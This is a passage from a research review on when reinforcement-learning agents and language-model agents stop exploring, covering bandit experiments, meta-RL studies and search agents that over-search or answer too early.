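Agents without memory, by contrast, can adapt only by changing their weights. In *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (2021), such an agent moves around a small grid with two coloured squares, one worth 1 and the other −1, and the values swap every 100,000 steps. The agent must make its choices less random to settle on the good square. After a swap, it faces effectively a new task because it cannot remember seeing the reversed values before. *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) notes that a memoryless agent must explore more after a switch, but that for some changes the best strategy may be to explore little. An agent with memory that had learned about the swaps could adapt after a single bad result.

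The best test so far uses four levers whose payoffs drift independently, so an agent can learn about a lever only by pulling it. Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, compared 24 network designs with 31 people over 300 pulls. The best design earned about as much as the people. The researchers then fitted models that predict each choice from a lever's estimated payoff, the uncertainty of that estimate and the agent's habit of repeating itself. People, unlike the networks, were more likely to choose a lever when they were more uncertain about it. The networks explored when they expected little reward, a pattern that resembles a simple rule of staying after a win and switching after a loss.

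Such a rule makes an agent try other levers after a drop in reward, but not for the reason the theory gives. In the example of the changing lever, the ideal agent leaves the safe lever every 27 steps to check the other one, even though the safe lever's reward hasn't dropped. An agent that switched only after losses would never check the other lever in this situation.

Flimm, Tuzsus and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity*, repeated the experiment with 180 networks of six sizes, from 48 to 576 units. Only the largest networks clearly favoured uncertain levers. They also made fewer random choices than the smallest networks and switched levers less often (12.9% of pulls versus 15%). People switched on 29% of pulls, but their earnings were not clearly different from those of the largest networks.

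More switching therefore does not indicate more deliberate exploration. Across all the networks, those that favoured uncertain levers more tended to earn more, but the relationship was weak and did not hold reliably among the largest networks alone. The results also suggest that some small networks fail to probe because they lack the capacity to track uncertainty, much as the language model that Rentschler and Roberts trained failed when its memory was too short. The fitted models hold an agent's preference for uncertain levers constant over the 300 pulls, so they cannot show whether it rises after a change.

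### When a new task no longer calls for a probe

If an agent can predict the next task, it may have no reason to explore when that task arrives. Poiani, Tirinzoni and Restelli (2021) studied this in simulated minigolf in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning by Tracking Task Non-stationarity*. The agent loses 1 point for each stroke that leaves the ball short of the hole and 100 if the ball goes past it. The ground's friction is unknown and changes over time.

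A variBAD agent treats the friction as unknown each time and begins with soft shots, which Poiani and colleagues interpret as a way of measuring it. When friction is high, these shots are wasted, because an agent given the friction value could safely hit harder from the start. Their own agent, TRIO, can play a strong first shot because it predicts the friction by fitting a curve to its past estimates. In one test, the friction rose gradually and then dropped sharply when workers repaired the course. TRIO predicted a further rise, hit too hard and overshot the hole, but it recovered within a few episodes.

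Soft shots also avoid the large penalty for overshooting, so they are partly caution. Even so, TRIO illustrates how an agent can stop probing on new tasks by using knowledge from earlier ones. This ability came from its designers, who built the curve-fitting part separately and added it to the trained networks. Skipping the probe is not always wise, since it made TRIO miss the repair.

### Unfamiliar tasks

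A network can also stop exploring because it has mistaken an unfamiliar task for a familiar one. AIhub's *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (2021) describes an agent that must guess the label of an image and may guess repeatedly. During training, the best strategy is to name the correct label at once, and the agent learns to do this for every training image. If it misjudges a new image, it repeats the same wrong label forever, because training gave it no reason to try a different one.

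Memory and Bayesian updating do not solve the problem if the real task is missing from the agent's prior. Suppose the agent from the noisy-lever example, which considers only success rates of 0.7 and 0.3, meets a lever with a success rate of 0.45. After 45 successes in 100 pulls, the odds that the lever is good are (3/7)¹⁰, or about 1 in 4,800. The agent is almost certain that the rate is 0.3, and more evidence of the same kind would make it more certain. If a safe lever gives a reward of 0.4, the agent switches to it, stops probing, and gets 0.05 less on average from every later pull.

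Wang and colleagues trained networks on pairs of levers whose chances of giving a reward added up to 1, then tested them on levers with unrelated chances. These networks earned less reward than networks trained on unrelated levers. They may have stopped exploring too early, because a lever that gave a reward 60% of the time was always the better one in training, while in the test the other lever might give one 90% of the time. The researchers measured lost reward and did not report when the networks stopped exploring, so this explanation is untested.

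Networks trained on mirrored levers with chances of 0.1 and 0.9 also did well on an unfamiliar, harder task with chances of 0.4 and 0.6, where they matched or slightly outperformed networks trained on that task. However, networks trained on the harder task did relatively poorly on the easier ones.

Random noise in a network's internal calculations may also help. Findling and Wyart (2024), in *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, trained networks on one task and tested them on versions with new kinds of uncertainty, including reversals. Networks with moderate noise adapted to these versions, while noise-free networks did not show the same signs of optimal inference. This is possibly because noise gradually degrades old memories, so the network learns to rely on recent results, which is useful if the task later changes.

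Another approach is to train an agent to recognise unfamiliar situations. A Bayes-optimal agent treats every uncertainty as if it knew the probabilities. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) wanted agents that respond differently when the probabilities are unknown, which economists call ambiguity.

In the main experiments by Grau-Moya and colleagues, an agent chooses between two urns of ten coloured marbles and receives a reward that depends on the colour it draws. The researchers first trained a group of networks separately on red, white and green marbles, worth −1, 0 and 1. The networks gave similar estimates for these colours but different estimates for new ones, because their training had not established what new colours were worth. The researchers then trained another network to make the final choice. Its only inputs were the average and spread of the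 group's estimates, which indicated whether a marble was unfamiliar but not what colour it was. They trained this network with blue marbles, which had not been used to train the group, and varied their value.

They then introduced yellow marbles, which were new to all the agents. As the number of yellow marbles in the mixed urn rose, agents that had lost reward for blue marbles during training increasingly chose the all-white urn, while agents for which blue marbles had brought high rewards increasingly chose the mixed urn. The same difference appeared when the agents had to discover the urns' contents over 20 draws, and in a small grid world where they could pick up unfamiliar grey marbles.

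Training can therefore make an agent more or less willing to try unfamiliar things, but this does not by itself correct a tendency to stop exploring too early. An agent that avoids the unfamiliar would recognise that it lacked knowledge and still not collect any. An agent that seeks the unfamiliar would collect more evidence, but it would do so because unfamiliar marbles used to bring rewards, and it might keep choosing them after learning that they no longer do. Grau-Moya and colleagues measured how often the agents chose unfamiliar marbles, but did not test whether they stopped choosing worthless ones.

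### Which predictions hold in trained networks

| Prediction from theory | Evidence from small trained networks |
|---|---|
| A longer lifetime leads to more exploration | Confirmed in a bandit and a maze by Lange and Sprekeler |
| With too little time or too little to gain, an agent never explores | Confirmed by Lange and Sprekeler, though near the boundary some networks fail to explore when they should |
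| An agent keeps probing options that may have changed | Partly confirmed: Flimm and colleagues found a clear preference for uncertain levers only in their largest networks |
| If options change too fast, probing them is not worthwhile | Untested |
| A chance of something better keeps a search going after a success | Partly confirmed by the maze, where agents with long lifetimes passed up smaller rewards |
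| The number of probes grows much more slowly than the lifetime | Untested |

Researchers could test both untested predictions with existing methods. They could train networks on the changing lever at several rates of change and check whether probing becomes more frequent and then disappears. For the last prediction, they could train networks on lifetimes from 100 to 10,000 pulls and count the probes. Lange and Sprekeler showed that the boundary moves with lifetime, but they did not report how fast the number of probes grows where networks do explore.

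All the confirmed predictions come from tasks small enough to analyse by hand or nearly so. Hoppmann and Scholz note that nobody has shown variBAD to be Bayes-optimal on more sophisticated tasks. They also describe HyperX, a later version that changes how the agent explores during training because rewards in some tasks were too rare. In such tasks, an agent trained on reward alone may never learn to probe.

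## Language models in bandits and repeated games

Meta-RL trained the small networks in the previous two sections to stop exploring at roughly the right time. Most language models have had no such training. They first learn to predict text, then to follow instructions and complete tasks. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* that meta-training is meant to teach an agent how to adapt, whereas a language model's ability to learn from its prompt is a side effect of the text it trained on. Ortega and colleagues' argument that training leads to a Bayes-optimal agent depends on a fixed task distribution and a reward totalled over each task. Without these, no theorem predicts that a language model will stop exploring at the right point, or that it will explore at all.

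A language model that settles on one option may have reached satiation because of what it has learned, or it may have committed prematurely. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) reserves the latter term for early settling that prevents useful revision. The model's choices can look the same in both cases. A wrong final choice doesn't prove that the agent committed too early either, since even the ideal agent with the noisy lever abandons a good lever 18% of the time.

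### Settling within a few rounds

The clearest case of premature commitment comes from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) ran it 20 times on a bandit with 500 pulls and counted "suffix failures", runs in which the agent never chose the best lever in the second half. At temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness in word choice, the model failed in 90% of runs. A simple greedy algorithm failed in 47%, and UCB (upper confidence bound) failed in 1%. UCB is a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to each lever's average reward, with a larger bonus for levers it has tried less, and pulls the lever with the highest total.

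The model chose the best lever on exactly 10% of pulls. This would fit if it pulled only that lever in two runs and never tried it in the other 18. If so, it had no evidence against the best lever in those 18 runs.

Raising the temperature to 1.5 removed the suffix failures, but the model still chose the best lever on only 68% of pulls, compared with 82% for UCB. Gurjar and colleagues argue that temperature is a poor substitute for exploration because it varies individual words, and the model may word its answer differently but still choose the same action. Prompting is also unreliable. They cite a 2024 study by Krishnamurthy and colleagues in which only one of 32 prompt designs led to robust exploration. That design combined GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning and a summary of past results prepared outside the model.

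In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the levers with other agents. In each of 50 rounds, a model had to pass a simple arithmetic question to one of two peers. Peer A answered correctly 60% of the time and peer B 50%. The model saw each peer's record, and the prompt reminded it that a peer with few attempts might need more testing. Choi and colleagues ran the test 30 times each with Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5. UCB mostly chose A but kept trying B. The language models usually chose the same peer in almost every round, and in some runs that peer was B.

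The peers are hard to tell apart, which weakens this result as evidence. Even an agent that gave each peer 25 questions would see A do better only about 72% of the time, so a Bayes-optimal agent would also finish some runs with B. Choosing B in every round loses only five correct answers on average.

A variation with a larger gap, in which A was right 10% of the time and B 50%, is more convincing. Qwen2.5-7B still often sent nearly every question to A. After one wrong answer from A, an agent that initially considered all success rates equally likely should expect A to be right a third of the time and B half the time. Even an agent choosing only for immediate reward would then switch, so the answers the model had seen can't explain why it stayed with A. GPT-5 spread its choices more widely than the other two models in several of the variations, but it still often settled almost entirely on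 one peer.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 on a choice between two planets, X and Y, that sometimes yield gold. The study ran 200 episodes of 100 choices for each combination of model, payoffs and randomness setting. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing first.

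When each planet gave a reward 25% of the time, the models made at least 80% of their choices on one planet in 90–97% of runs at the least random setting. They switched after only 3–9% of failures. Settling on one planet didn't reduce their expected reward, because the planets were equally good, but the models couldn't have known this in advance. An agent that started with no prior belief about either planet would probably have switched more often after so many failures.

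When X paid off 75% of the time and Y 25%, the models chose X on 95–98% of trials. The test can't show whether this was satiation, because the models almost always picked X first, whatever the payoffs, and a model that answered "X" every time without reading the results would have scored even better. Making Y the better planet would have been a fairer test.

### Working out the right choice and not making it

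Schmied and colleagues studied three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model on bandits with 50 pulls. With ten levers, the two larger models tried 6.5 of them on average, and the smallest tried four. The number of levers tried stopped rising after about ten pulls. With 20 levers, the largest model tried 45% of them.

Leaving levers untried can be reasonable. With 20 levers, the two larger models lost less reward than UCB, which has to try every lever at least once. Schmied and colleagues call this an artefact of the short episode, but a reward-maximising agent should leave some options untried when the episode is short.

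Schmied and colleagues next asked the largest model, with 27 billion weights, to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each lever's score and act on the result. It identified the right lever 87% of the time. But even when its calculation was correct, it chose that lever only 21% of the time. In 58% of those cases it made the greedy choice, which they define as the highest-scoring lever among those already tried. The greedy choice differs from the right one only if the right lever is untried, so the model had worked out that it should try a new lever but chose a familiar one.

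Schmied and colleagues also found that when the history repeated one action many times, the smallest model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even if that action had earned low rewards. The largest model did so 14% of the time. A model that does this can get stuck on one action, since each repetition makes the next one more likely.

Choi and colleagues found a different obstacle in Qwen2.5-7B, which could use UCB scores well but could not reliably calculate them. Choosing between two peers that were right 60% and 40% of the time, it picked the worse one in most of the last ten rounds in 50% of runs. Giving it the UCB formula lowered this to 23%, and giving it the calculated scores lowered it to zero. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so both explanations may be right.

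### Newer models, and what the words suggest

Some recent models do well in simple cases. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models three levers that always paid 75, 50 and 25. They measured lost reward on a scale from 0 (always the best lever) to 1 (always the worst). When the levers had meaningless names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15 and Qwen3-32B about 0.16, compared with 0.15 for UCB. These two models seem to have tried the levers and then kept to the best, which may be the closest that a language model without special training has come to satiation. The test is easy, though, because one pull shows what a lever will always pay. A third model, OLMo-3.1-32B, scored between 0.29 and 0.47.

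The names then made a large difference. When the worst lever was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen3-32B scored 0.79 on the plain bandit task, and OLMo-3.1-32B scored 1.00 on a version about recommending clothes, which means it chose the worst option every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was less affected, with scores of 0.17 to 0.27.

Austin and colleagues treat this as a departure from reward-driven behaviour. But a Bayes-optimal agent that trusted the names would also see little reason to try a lever called "Lowest", and its mistake would be in its prior. Whether a language model has stopped exploring too early therefore depends partly on what it believed before the first pull, which the experimenter usually doesn't know.

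*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tested several newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 4.7, on a simulated search for a good protein variant. An agent has 60 noisy measurements, which it orders four at a time, and can use each to test a new candidate or re-test an old one. At the end it names one candidate, and its score is that candidate's true value. The models had no tools, and their only memory was the history of orders and readings in each prompt.

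The results on a computer-generated set of candidates, where the best possible score was 8.76, were:

| Agent | Share of measurements spent on re-tests | True value of final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Simple scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro often chose its winner after a single reading, which suggests premature commitment. The three models that re-tested most used half to nearly all of their measurements on re-tests even when Karim and Keon removed the noise and repeating a measurement could give no new information.

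Karim and Keon found that the re-testing came from a shortage of new candidates to propose, in a task that required the models to keep ordering measurements, rather than from a preference for useless information. Providing a list of untried candidates reduced the re-testing, while providing a summary of the model's own readings changed it by at most five percentage points.

### What training on reward changes

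Schmied and colleagues also trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models on bandits, crediting each choice with the reward that followed it in the episode. This training is close to the meta-RL of earlier sections, and both models lost less reward after it. The share of levers the smallest model tried fell at first, then rose to about 12 percentage points above where it had started, but the model still explored too little. Adding a reward of 1 each time it tried a lever for the first time raised that share from 50% to 70% and improved its results further.

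Making the agent try every lever at the start helped most. With this change, the largest model nearly matched UCB without extra training. Evidently the model could use information well but explored too little to gather it.

Training on reward can also make a model more likely to stop exploring. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on five-lever bandits lasting 50 pulls and tested it on 64 bandits lasting 300. Their best version earned a reward in training whenever its choice matched UCB's. It chose the best lever 86% of the time, compared with 63% before training and 81% for UCB itself. But in 9.4% of runs it never chose the best lever during the second half, which didn't happen in any of the untrained model's runs.

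Chen, Chen and colleagues take this as a warning that training encourages short-sighted choices. However, the 9.4% represents only six runs, compared with three for UCB and three for a version trained only on the bandit's own rewards. The untrained model's perfect record isn't a sign of good exploration either. It never abandoned the best lever because it never really settled on any lever, and it kept losing reward by pulling worse ones. Counting suffix failures penalises an agent for stopping exploration, even when stopping is reasonable, but doesn't penalise one that never stops.

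The trained model's written reasoning nearly always included an altered UCB formula. In standard UCB, the bonus for a lever that isn't being pulled grows slowly with the total number of pulls, so the algorithm eventually returns to every lever. In the altered version, the bonus depends only on how often the agent has pulled that lever, so a lever that does badly at first may never be pulled again. Such a formula can be sensible, since the Gittins index also depends only on a lever's own record. But nobody has shown that this model's version stops exploring at the right point.

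### Training across repeated attempts

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied meta-RL to longer tasks, giving Qwen3-4B up to three attempts at each. After a failure, the model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong, then started again with the reflection and the record of the failed attempt in its prompt. Training gave early actions credit for success in later attempts, with the credit multiplied by 0.6 for each attempt of delay. Training for the comparison model used the same number of attempts but treated each as a separate task.

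The tasks were Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; MineSweeper, on a 6 × 6 board with three hidden mines; and Webshop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find a particular product. The table compares meta-RL with the strongest ordinary RL method.

| Task | Training | Success within 1 attempt | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary RL | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
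| Sokoban | Meta-RL | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | Ordinary RL | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper | Meta-RL | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | Ordinary RL | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop | Meta-RL | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

Part of meta-RL's gain comes from memory, because the ordinary models in this table had no access to their earlier attempts. When Jiang and colleagues gave them the same memory, meta-RL led by 8 points in Sokoban, 14 in MineSweeper and 15 in Webshop after three attempts.

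In MineSweeper and Webshop, the meta-trained model did worse than the ordinary one on the first attempt but better by the second, as one would expect from an agent that gives up some early success for information. It had no such early disadvantage in Sokoban, where the whole board is visible from the start. Its improvement there probably comes from correcting bad plans, since there are no hidden facts to discover.

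These results don't show whether exploration falls once the agent has learned enough. Each trial ended at the first success, so the agent never had to choose between repeating a solution and looking for a better one. Jiang and colleagues found that the meta-trained model's attempts varied more than the ordinary RL model's, but they measured this variation for each model as a whole, not from one attempt to the next.

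Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B on five games, with three attempts at each, and tested it on a maze and a code-breaking game not used in training. In the maze, it succeeded on 55% of third attempts, compared with 22% for the untrained model. The agent visited 4.69 new states in the second attempt if the first had failed, and 1.48 in the third if both earlier attempts had failed.

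Exploration therefore fell, but not because of satiation, since the count covers only runs in which the agent had not yet found the goal. A model trained on single attempts showed almost the same drop, from 4.11 to 1.27. Perhaps fewer new places were within reach by the third attempt. Counting new states after a success would be a better test. Training rewarded every successful attempt, so an agent that had found the goal should go straight back to it.

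*MAGE* (2026) describes a similar method that trains a model over several episodes against the same opponent, using the reward from the final episode. If rewards from earlier episodes don't count, training gives the agent no reason to stop probing before the last one.

### Telling premature commitment from satiation

The right measurement is the value of one more probe when the agent stops, given what it has seen and how much time is left. If the expected gain in later reward exceeds the immediate loss, the agent has stopped too early. Otherwise, its behaviour is consistent with satiation. To calculate this, the experimenter needs to tell the model which tasks are possible, how likely each one is and when the episode ends. Giving the options neutral names and shuffling their order would reduce the influence of the model's other expectations.

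A single well-timed stop could be luck or the result of a fixed routine, so the experimenter should also give the model prepared histories that differ only in their evidence. For the noisy lever with a discount factor of 0.9, the ideal agent quits once failures outnumber successes by two. One history could be a success, a failure, a success and a failure, and the other a failure, a success and two failures. Both contain four pulls and end in a failure, but the ideal agent would pull the lever again after the first history and quit after the second. A model that always settled after four pulls, or that reacted only to the latest result, would do the same thing after both.

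The same method can test whether a model that has stopped exploring will start again. After the model has settled on an uncertain option, the experimenter could add a run of failures to its record. A model that stopped because of the evidence should resume exploring once its belief in the option has fallen far enough, while a model that was only repeating itself would keep choosing the same option. Schmied and colleagues have already used prepared histories to study repetition.

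*When Agents Commit Too Soon* instead proposes examining the model's internal activity. It runs the same task several times and measures how similar that activity is across runs at a given step. High similarity may indicate that the model has settled, but it could also occur because every run had already met the same decisive evidence. Researchers would still need to compare this similarity with the value of exploring further.

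## Language-model agents that search: do they stop when they know enough?

Most tests of agents that answer questions with a search tool don't penalize searching, whereas each probe in a bandit loses reward on average. Language models in bandits often settled on an option too early. Search agents sometimes answer too early as well, but many also keep searching when another search is very unlikely to help.

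Searching stops being useful once the agent has the answer and more results could only confirm it. It also stops being useful when the agent lacks the answer but has good reason to give up on the source, as the ideal agent gives up on the noisy lever. Researchers have tested these cases separately, and the most careful experiment concerns a source that has stopped working.

### A search tool that fails on purpose

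Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested seven language-model agents on questions that each require facts from two Wikipedia articles. Each question came with its own ten paragraphs, two of which held the necessary facts. The agent had eight actions in total, and with each one it could search the paragraphs, look up a keyword in the current article, or give its final answer.

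The researchers made the tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from other questions' collections. The tool worked throughout some runs and failed throughout others. It could also fail for the first one, two or three results and then recover, or break down from the third result onwards. To do well, an agent had to keep trying long enough to benefit from tools that recovered, without using up its whole budget on those that didn't.

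After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful or useless. The original run continued without the question, so asking it could not affect what the agent did. The researchers could then compare the agent's judgments with its actions.

### Comparing agents at the same step

If the tool fails from the start, the number of useless results equals the number of steps. An agent that always answers at its sixth action then looks as if it is responding to five useless results, when it is only counting steps. To distinguish these behaviors, Zhang and colleagues compared histories of equal length. In one group, the agent had judged every result useless. In the other, it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful, so its current run of useless results was shorter. Their measure is the share of cases in which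 the agent answers in the all-useless group, minus the share in the mixed group. They exclude the final action because any sensible agent would answer then.

The prepared histories suggested earlier for the noisy lever use the same idea. An agent scores zero if it stops at a fixed time or at the deadline, and above zero if it stops because useless results have accumulated. Simulated agents with known stopping rules scored as expected, provided their rule could take effect within the eight actions.

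A negative score is harder to interpret, because an agent that has already found something useful has a good reason to answer. The researchers therefore also fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of an earlier useful result from that of the current run of useless ones.

### Recognising useless results and searching on

In the judgments Zhang and colleagues recorded, the agents called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. This range excludes Claude Sonnet 5, because they did not save most of its judgments. Most of the agents could also recognise a useful result. When they first saw a paragraph with a necessary fact, four of them called it useful 77–98% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 57% of the time. Search-R1, an agent trained to search by reinforcement learning, called 89% of genuine results useless, so its judgments are not very informative.

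The agents rarely acted on these judgments. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven answered on at most 7% of questions:

| Agent | Questions with five useless results in a row | Questions the agent then answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 282 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 |

Otherwise they usually searched until their actions ran out, which counted as a wrong answer. But they could often have answered from memory. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to answer after the fifth useless result, it was right on 114 of the 284 questions. The three smallest models were right 15–17% of the time if they had to answer at that point, and at most 7% of the time if they kept searching.

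For those three models, each further useless result lowered the estimated probability of answering by between 0.01 and 0.02, so useless results did not bring the models closer to stopping.

The agents usually kept searching even when their own estimates favoured answering. To test whether they expected more searching to help, the researchers asked, again on a copy, how likely the agent was to succeed if it continued and if it answered now. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering at 595 decision points, but it answered at only 32 of them. Qwen2.5-7B's estimates favoured answering at 2,443, and it answered at 267. This resembles what Schmied and colleagues found in bandits, where a model worked out the right lever and then pulled another.

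The basic prompt did not mention the eight-action limit or that an unanswered question would count as wrong. An agent that thinks it can search indefinitely without penalty has no reason to give up, so these results alone don't prove that the agents made a mistake. The versions with more informative prompts are a fairer test.

### Deadlines and prices

The table gives the equal-step score for four versions of the experiment, with average success across the six kinds of tool behaviour in brackets. In the last version, the program running the agent removed the search options after five useless judgments in a row, so the agent had to answer.

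| Model | Basic prompt | Limit stated | Limit and price stated | Forced to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 (19.2%) | −0.18 (32.8%) | −0.18 (32.6%) | +0.33 (23.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 (26.3%) | −0.10 (31.2%) | −0.17 (31.7%) | +0.37 (32.8%) |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 (44.8%) | −0.20 (46.4%) | −0.19 (45.8%) | +0.33 (47.4%) |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 (50.9%) | 0.00 (58.1%) | +0.09 (57.5%) | +0.33 (57.2%) |

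Telling the models their action limit raised every model's success, but the three smaller models mostly waited until the last action to answer. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit to 16, the typical answer with a failing tool moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. On these questions, Qwen3-8B's tool calls rose from 5.8 to 12.0, while its success fell from 20.3% to 18.3%. Qwen3-32B answered only one step later, but it made 46% more calls for almost no gain.

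This is clear evidence that the smaller models stopped because of the deadline, but not that they were wrong to. If searches are free and the limit is known, an ideal agent would also wait until its last action to answer, since another search might help and it can still answer from memory at the end. Its stopping point would therefore move with the deadline too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that answering at a known deadline doesn't reduce success when calls are free.

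In the third version, the prompt offered 1 point for a correct answer and deducted 0.05 for each search or lookup, which changes what the ideal agent would do. Another search is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points. After five useless results, Qwen3-8B is right about 15% of the time from memory, compared with 60% when the tool works throughout. Even if one more search could restore accuracy to 60%, it would be worthwhile only if the tool had more than an 11% chance of recovering. The true chance was zero, because no tool in the main experiment recovered after more than three failures, but the agents had no way to determine this.

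The three smaller models still answered at the deadline, and their scores after the penalty were about the same as without it. Qwen3-32B's stopping followed the evidence slightly, but this effect disappeared when the researchers compared only runs with the same kind of tool failure. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, answered almost every question when the penalty and limit were stated, typically at the seventh action, and succeeded more often than when the program forced it to stop. But at a given step, it was no more likely to answer after a longer failure.

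Other kinds of help changed when the models stopped, but didn't make stopping depend on the evidence. When allowed to answer from memory, Qwen3-8B answered too soon. If the tool was set to recover after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing a genuine result. The three smaller models still did not stop when shown a running count of the results they had judged useless.

### Larger models and trained searchers

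Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without prompting. Because its judgments were mostly missing, Zhang and colleagues compared how it behaved at the same step when its tool had failed from the start and when the tool had failed only from the third result. It was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when the tool had failed from the start. But the unaided version still ran out of actions on 29 of 65 questions where the forced-stopping version had judged five results in a row useless. The comparison is exploratory and covers only 100 questions.

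Search-R1 is a more direct test of what training on reward teaches, because its training included questions of the same kind. When the search tool failed, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until its budget ran out on 45%. Its training had therefore produced both early and late stops, but at the same step, it was no more likely to answer if the tool had been failing for longer.

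Longer reasoning did not solve the problem either. When the tool kept failing, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with its reasoning mode on, compared with 11% with the mode off. But with reasoning on, it also answered before seeing any genuine result on 47% of questions where the tool recovered after two failures. If the experiment had included only tools that never recover, the model's early stopping would have looked like good judgment.

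### What forced stopping shows

Forcing the agent to answer after five useless results produces a positive equal-step score by design, so the more informative result is the rise in average success, which was 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for five of the models. Claude Sonnet 5's gain of 2.2 points was not statistically significant. The rule also kept the typical stopping point the same when the limit doubled. The agents' judgments of usefulness therefore contained information that the agents were not using. However, a crude check that classified a result as useless if it shared few words with the question worked about as well as those judgments.

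The main findings held on 300 new questions and on a fact-checking task. Zhang and colleagues caution that they created the failures themselves, mostly with unrelated paragraphs that are easy to recognise, whereas real tools may return partial or outdated information. In a harder version with paragraphs on the right topic, the open models' judgments were somewhat less accurate, and the models answered after five useless results on 2–23% of questions.

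The threshold of five also suits tools that recover quickly or not at all. In tests with tools that recovered only after five failures, forced stopping lowered Qwen3-8B's success by 21 percentage points and Qwen3-32B's by 14. The right time to give up depends on how often tools recover, just as the cutoff for the noisy lever depends on how many levers are good.

None of this tests what an agent does once it has the answer, because the agents had learned that their source was bad but were still uncertain about the question.

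### Searching after the answer is available

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) examines searches that no longer improve the answer. For questions a model had answered correctly, the researchers cut off its searches at each possible point and had it answer with what it had found so far. They counted the fewest searches that still led to a correct answer as the number the model needed. Six models made an average of 0.620 searches per question when 0.364 would have been enough, an excess of 70.5%.

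In absolute terms, that is about one unnecessary search for every four questions. The measure also relies on hindsight. A model that is 60% sure of an answer has good reason to check it, but the check counts as excess if the answer proves correct, so even an ideal agent would over-search by this standard. The measure covers only questions that the model handled correctly, so it leaves out searches that ended in a wrong answer.

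Half of the 1,188 questions in the test have no definite answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, and the correct response is to say so. With search available, the models' accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8% on average, while the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Documents rarely state that something is unknown, and only 13–22% of those retrieved for the unanswerable questions gave any sign that the question had no answer. When all the retrieved documents gave such a sign, the models declined to answer about 90% of the time or more. They apparently treated a search that found no answer as weaker evidence than documents indicating that none existed.

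Xie and colleagues used an overall measure called "tokens per correctness", where a token is a short piece of text. They added the tokens a model wrote, a quarter of those it read and 500 for each search, then divided the total by the number of correct responses. When they raised the maximum number of searches for OpenAI's o4-mini from 3 to 19, tokens per correctness nearly doubled, from 4,661 to 9,120, while overall accuracy fell slightly, from 60.9% to 60.1%. Average tokens per correctness was also 3.6 times as high with a noisy document collection as with an up-to-date Wikipedia, which suggests that poor results prolonged the search, as they did in the experiment with the failing tool.

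Xie and colleagues conclude that reasoning models and deep-research systems over-search more than other models. OpenAI's deep-research version of o4-mini used 38,900 tokens per correct response, more than 221 times as many as GPT-4o-mini without search. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high almost tripled the tokens it used per correct response, but raised its accuracy on answerable questions only from 74.1% to 74.6%.

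But the measure counts everything the model writes, so a model that thinks for longer scores worse even if it searches no more. In the only pair of related models with published search counts, the reasoning model o4-mini made 0.414 searches per question, about half of GPT-4o-mini's 0.826. Its excess was also smaller, at 63.6% compared with 75.4%. There is good evidence that reasoning and deep-research systems use more computation for each correct response, but weaker evidence that reasoning models make more unnecessary searches.

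### Answering before the evidence is sufficient

Some agents stop too early. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined 28,493 records of agents answering questions with a search tool. A language model rated how clear each search's results were and whether they contained enough information. The researchers called an answer overconfident if the agent gave it without ever finding results that were both clear and sufficient.

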